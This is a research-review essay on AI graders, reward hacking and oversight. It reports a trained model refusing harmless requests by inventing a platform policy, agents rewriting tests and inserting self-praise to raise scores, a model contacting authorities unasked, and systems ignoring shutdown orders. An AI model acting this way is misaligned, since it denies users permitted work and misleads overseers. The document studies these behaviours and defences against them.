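A grader that reasons before it scores ought to be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests whose answers no program can check. They had a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9 as the reference grader, then trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller graders scored immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do partly by imitating the reference grader.

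Next, the researchers used the small graders to train three other models, then used the reference grader to score the results on 1,000 new requests. They had not used the reference grader in this second round of training, so its scores were an independent check.

The graders that did not reason failed in the familiar way. The models they trained eventually earned almost perfect scores from them, while the same models' scores from the reference grader rose at first and then fell. Larger graders delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Giving a grader detailed marking criteria for each request did not prevent it either.

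With the reasoning graders, the reference grader's scores kept rising, even though a model based on Llama 3.1 had learned after long training to refuse harmless requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that a platform policy prohibited writing essays, made up the policy's text, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy.

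The reference grader gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, where a different grader, GPT-4.1, compared the model's answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small model won about 90 per cent of the comparisons in creative writing and ranked above much stronger systems. The other two models Liu and colleagues trained did less well on this benchmark, so not every system will find such an effective trick.

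The independent check may have failed because the reasoning graders had been trained on the reference grader's reasoning, so a trick that worked on them was likely to work on it too. When the researchers trained reasoning graders without that step, the resulting models fooled their own graders but not the reference grader. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share some weaknesses, though Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

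The largest grader that did not reason and the smaller reasoning grader produced very different models, but testing the graders in advance would not have predicted that difference. On a fixed set of answers, the non-reasoning grader agreed with the reference grader slightly more closely, scoring 87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement.

### Closing one gap can open another

A developer who discovers what a grader wrongly rewards can try to correct the grader. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, which are graders trained to score answers. An older one gave longer answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, gave longer answers lower scores even when the longer answer was right.

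All five graders also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. Graders like these would train a system to hide a weak reading, whereas U.S. tax law gives a taxpayer a reason to disclose one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) shows that correcting one bias in a grader can introduce others. The researchers trained a small model with a penalty for length, and its answers became shorter as intended. But it also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers cannot reliably distinguish a real correction from one that replaces one bias with another. Developers also have to examine the answers a system gives after training against the corrected grader.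 None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

Another approach is to let the grader decide less. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the model could raise its score by inserting praise for its own predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* then based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence. This works only for the parts of a task that rules can check, and rules can seldom determine what an instruction means.

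### The same judge, many thousands of times

A separate grader is like a judge who hears the same litigant many thousands of times. After each hearing, the litigant learns his score, drops the arguments that did badly and repeats the ones that did well. The judge has no stake in any of the cases, so recusal law gives no grounds to remove her. But the litigant will gradually discover which arguments work on her, including some that work only because of quirks in how she reads. He need not be dishonest for this to happen, because the scores determine which arguments he keeps, whether or not he believes them.

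In Liu and colleagues' longest runs, a single grader scored more than a million answers, which gave the model more practice than any real litigant gets. The graders also did not change during training and had no memory of earlier answers, whereas a human judge would notice a pattern, remember being misled and become harder to persuade.

A court also has an opposing party, who would have pointed out that no policy against essays existed. Liu and colleagues tried something that looks like an adversarial hearing by having graders compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one alone. But both answers came from the model in training, so neither was written to expose the other's tricks. The model trained by the reasoning grader learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

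## What can be done when every available reader has a stake?

Recusal works only if someone else can decide the case without the same conflict. The Pinochet appeal could go to law lords with no tie to Amnesty International. Developers who take a decision away from one copy of a model often give it to another copy with the same trained habits. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Will*, where every federal judge had an interest in judges' pay, and it applied the rule of necessity.

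How much a second reader helps depends on where the first one's bias came from. A fresh copy of the same model avoids only a bias that arose during the conversation. A model from another developer may also lack the trained habit of rewriting tests, unless that developer rewarded passing tests in the same way.

Adding more readers doesn't solve the problem if they share the same slant. Suppose five models read an instruction, each misreads it 20 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a slant that all five share, so they are all wrong together in 10 per cent of cases. The majority is then wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and adding more models with the same slant can't bring that below 10 per cent. The shared errors are also the hardest to notice,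 because all the models agree when they make them.

### Recusal without self-report

The blogger elmerdata, in *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, considers an AI system that interviews job applicants, scores their answers and recommends whom to hire. If the job involves choosing which AI systems the employer buys, the system is assessing someone who may later decide whether to keep it. The U.S. National Science Foundation, which relies on outside reviewers to assess research proposals, removes reviewers who have a conflict of interest rather than asking them to be more impartial. elmerdata argues that an AI system's conflict also comes from its position, so nobody has to settle whether the system wants anything.

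Whether this interviewer has an interest is debatable, because a deployed model normally receives no reward for a recommendation. elmerdata answers that training and selection reward continued use. That may be true of a product line over several years, but many steps separate one hiring recommendation from the training of a later model. The Supreme Court called a similarly remote gain speculative when it declined to disqualify Justice Embry's colleagues in *Aetna*.

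The essay's objections to recusal apply even where the conflict is real. A replacement may share whatever produced the conflict, and a system that must report its own conflicts has to be trustworthy about the thing in doubt. Claude Mythos 5, for example, seldom noted in its reasoning the signs that a system was real, though fresh copies of it recognised them. elmerdata also warns that a capable system could withdraw strategically, to send a decision to a friendlier reader, or stay on undetected when it should withdraw.

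elmerdata therefore proposes a conflict registry, a list of decision types that people draw up in advance and check outside the model. For the interviewer, the list would include any job that touches on buying AI models, choosing vendors or running the interviewing system itself. In those cases the model would still hold the interview and write an assessment against published criteria, but it would not give a score. A second system would assess the transcript independently, a person would look into any serious disagreement, and a named manager would sign the decision and give reasons the applicant could contest.

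The federal recusal statute treats shares similarly, and it works because anyone can look up who owns a share. A registry should work well wherever a program can detect the conflict without the model's help. For the coding agent, the registry could cover any change to a file the grader reads, though it wouldn't have to forbid such changes. A user whose firm had just raised its prices could quickly approve a new expected price, and she would also see the rewrites that hide a fault.

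Outside checks can fail too, as Anthropic's did when a faulty set-up left Mythos 5 connected to the internet.

A registry also misses conflicts that nobody knows how to list. For example, an agent that guesses its way through a mathematics problem touches no special file. A list organised by subject, like the interviewer's, would miss a habit of reading instructions narrowly, because that habit appears in ordinary work. Developers could flag every task in which one reading might score better than another, but that would probably include most programming tasks, too many for people to review. The recusal statute fills such gaps with a general standard, but the challenged judge is usually the one who applies it to each case.

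For most decisions, then, the interested reader will keep reading. Developers can still try to limit how much its interest matters.

### Leaving the reader less to decide

A clearer rule would have left Justice Embry less to decide in his own favour. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how unsettled the rules in an AI constitution are.

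One of Anthropic's published principles asked a model to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". If a user asks for help faking the results of a clinical trial, a cautious model might read the principle as a reason to refuse. Nadeem, He and colleagues point out in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that a model could also read it as a reason to e-mail the drug regulator without telling the user. Anthropic had reported that a Claude model sometimes tried to contact the authorities about conduct it judged seriously immoral, although the paper accepts that this behaviour is hard to trace to any one principle.

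The researchers turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into plain requirements and asked five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations on two requirements, that the reply recognise a right to universal equality and that it "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

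To measure the size of a disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy. If a share p of the readers say that a reply complies, the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the readers' verdicts, in bits, is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly between two readings. With five readers, it is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

One way to lower this figure is to tell every reader to interpret in the same way. The researchers wrote twelve instructions based on methods that lawyers use. One was to read narrowly and keep to the text, another was to read broadly in light of the rule's purpose, and ten were adapted from the canons of construction, which are traditional maxims for reading statutes. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, to a degree that varied with the model and the rule. The researchers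 tested the instructions on the five rules that divided the models most, and found that giving no instruction produced the most disagreement or close to it. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other way is to redraft the rule. The researchers simulated twelve readers by giving one Qwen model each of the twelve instructions in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules that divided these readers most, and the researchers searched for wordings that divided them less. In one version of the search, they also penalised large edits. The table gives shortened wordings and the average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the search.

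| Original: the response must ... | Redraft: the response must ... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, family and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
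| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in these five. But the first redraft changes the duty from opposing torture to not promoting it. A soup recipe satisfies the new rule, while readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. Few everyday conversations involve torture, so much of the improvement may come from settling irrelevant cases like this. That would be useful, but we would learn little from it about how readers handle the cases the rule is for.

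Models can also agree on a wrong reading. He et al. concede that redrafting a rule does not guarantee the meaning its author intended. If five models had the same slant, the entropy of their answers would be 0, and a developer who watched only that figure would conclude that the rule was clear.

Nobody has tested these methods on models with a known stake in the answer. They would probably help a little, since a stricter instruction partly restored compliance in Howe and Carroll's models and a reworded question made Farnsworth's law students less partisan. A simple next experiment would be to give Howe and Carroll's trained copies each of the twelve instructions. Whatever the result, someone other than the reader would have to choose the instruction, because a reader that can choose between "narrow" and "broad" regains its discretion.

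### A system that asks

A developer can also try to leave the final reading with the user by building a system that is unsure what she wants and so has a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, works out when that reason exists. In the game, a robot does not know the value, U, that an action has for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human choose between those two. If she knows U and chooses well, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. That is never less than the robot could get by deciding for itself, and it is more whenever the robot believes U could be either positive or negative.

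Suppose the coding agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a failing test is out of date, in which case rewriting it is worth 10 to the user. Otherwise the rewrite hides a real fault and costs her 20. The choices are worth

rewriting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

asking first: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Asking is worth more because the user blocks the harmful rewrites. If the agent were 99 per cent sure, asking would be worth 9.9 and not asking 9.7, a gain of only 0.2. Questions also take up the user's time. If the time spent on each one reduces the value to her by 1, the agent should ask only while it is less than 95 per cent sure.

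The user's mistakes also weaken the case for asking. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the agent does better to act without asking once it is about 95 per cent sure, even if asking takes no time or effort.

Critics of this approach object that the system defers only while it is uncertain about what the user wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that treats a user's instructions as evidence of what she wants will eventually learn all it can from them, and her objections will then give it no new information. This does no harm if the system has reached the right conclusion, but if its starting assumptions ruled out the truth, it will confidently overrule her. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which errors in a system's model of human preferences lead it to ignore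 an order to shut down.

A stake may remove doubt that ought to remain, and so may undermine the defence that a well-built system would keep some doubt and never rule the truth out. Farnsworth's more partisan students seldom saw ambiguity, and the graders that Fein and colleagues examined marked down wrong answers that admitted uncertainty. Training an agent against such graders would probably teach it to sound sure, and perhaps to act as if it were sure.

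The game also leaves out the stake, because the robot and the human have the same payoff, so the robot loses nothing when she switches it off. But an agent whose reward depends on passing tests gives up a likely reward if it asks to make the rewrite and she refuses. Developers would have to reward asking, and if they rewarded it too much, the agent would ask about everything.

### Approval that the action cannot change

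The last approach accepts that the system will pursue approval and tries to stop it from influencing the approval it gets. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a method called decoupled approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent carries out an attempt and the grader scores it, so an attempt that corrupts the score also receives the corrupted score. Under decoupled approval, the agent generates two attempts independently. It carries out one, and a supervisor says how much she approves of the other, which is not carried out.

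Call the attempt it carries out a and the proposal b. If carrying out a distorts the supervisor's verdict by some amount C(a), the training algorithm receives

score for b = true approval of b + C(a)

Because the agent chose b independently of a, the distortion is the same on average whatever b is. If rewriting the tests adds 0.5 to the next verdict, proposed repairs are as likely to receive the extra 0.5 as proposed rewrites, so neither gains an advantage. Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated world where the agent could interfere with the objects that carried its feedback. Ordinary agents learned to interfere, while agents trained with decoupled approval mostly learned the intended task.

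The distortion does not cancel out if it differs between proposals. For example, an agent that carried out a rewrite might leave a comment in the code claiming that all the expected charges were out of date. A supervisor who believed it would judge rewrites, but not other proposals, more favourably. The method also protects her judgment from interference without improving it, so she must still be able to recognise a bad proposal before anyone carries it out.

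A more recent method for tasks with several steps is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, from Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). The optimisation is "myopic" because training adjusts each step according to that step's own reward and ignores what later steps earn. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer who rewards a step considers how useful she expects it to be later.

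In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its score depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. Under MONA, the step that wrote the tests gained nothing when the program later passed them, and the model did not learn to make them easy. MONA removes the kind of gain that worried Madison, because the step that writes the rule no longer receives the reward for applying it.

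MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so it would not help if the coding agent interpreted its instruction and rewrote the tests in the same step. It also limits the system to steps whose value the overseer can foresee, so the system may fail to learn a good but unusual method. If the overseer waits to see how a step turned out before approving it, the later reward influences training again. Vermeule's point that more impartiality often means less expertise applies here too. An overseer who approves steps is also still a grader, so over long training the system may learn to take steps that she wrongly accepts.

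### Developers who read their own rules

A registry, a redrafted rule and an approved step all depend on a person, who usually works for the developer. Leading developers publish safety policies that set thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. The developer writes the threshold, tests the model, decides whether it has crossed, and may have to delay a product if it has. The company therefore has a stake in how the threshold is interpreted, and employees who own its shares have a personal financial stake too.

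In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), its steps are voluntary and include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

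In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. METR also keeps the team's work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval before it publishes.

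OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The tasks are narrower. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Under the terms it accepted, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

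The terms of a reviewer's access matter because she can correct an interested reader only if she knows what that reader knew. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

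Better access would not settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Both companies choose their own. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, which says evaluators need financial independence.

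METR is in a less awkward position, though it still depends on the developers. Its *Featured Research* page discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to their models and tokens for using them. METR could hardly assess their systems without that access. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) list subtler ties, such as assessors who own shares in a developer or later take a job there. They compare the danger to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

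The reform in Gujarat combined random assignment of auditors, central funding and backchecks. AI developers have so far relied mainly on letting evaluators publish, which helps only if evaluators are willing to risk losing access. It is encouraging that OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, even though METR had published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents in August.

Pooled funding would weaken the financial tie. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few organisations can do this work and METR already does it for both companies. Evaluators who all need the developers' permission to see anything share a conflict of interest, much as copies of one model do.

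Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner answers to a regulator that can order the bank to change course. Under the terms Anthropic has announced, METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to release it.
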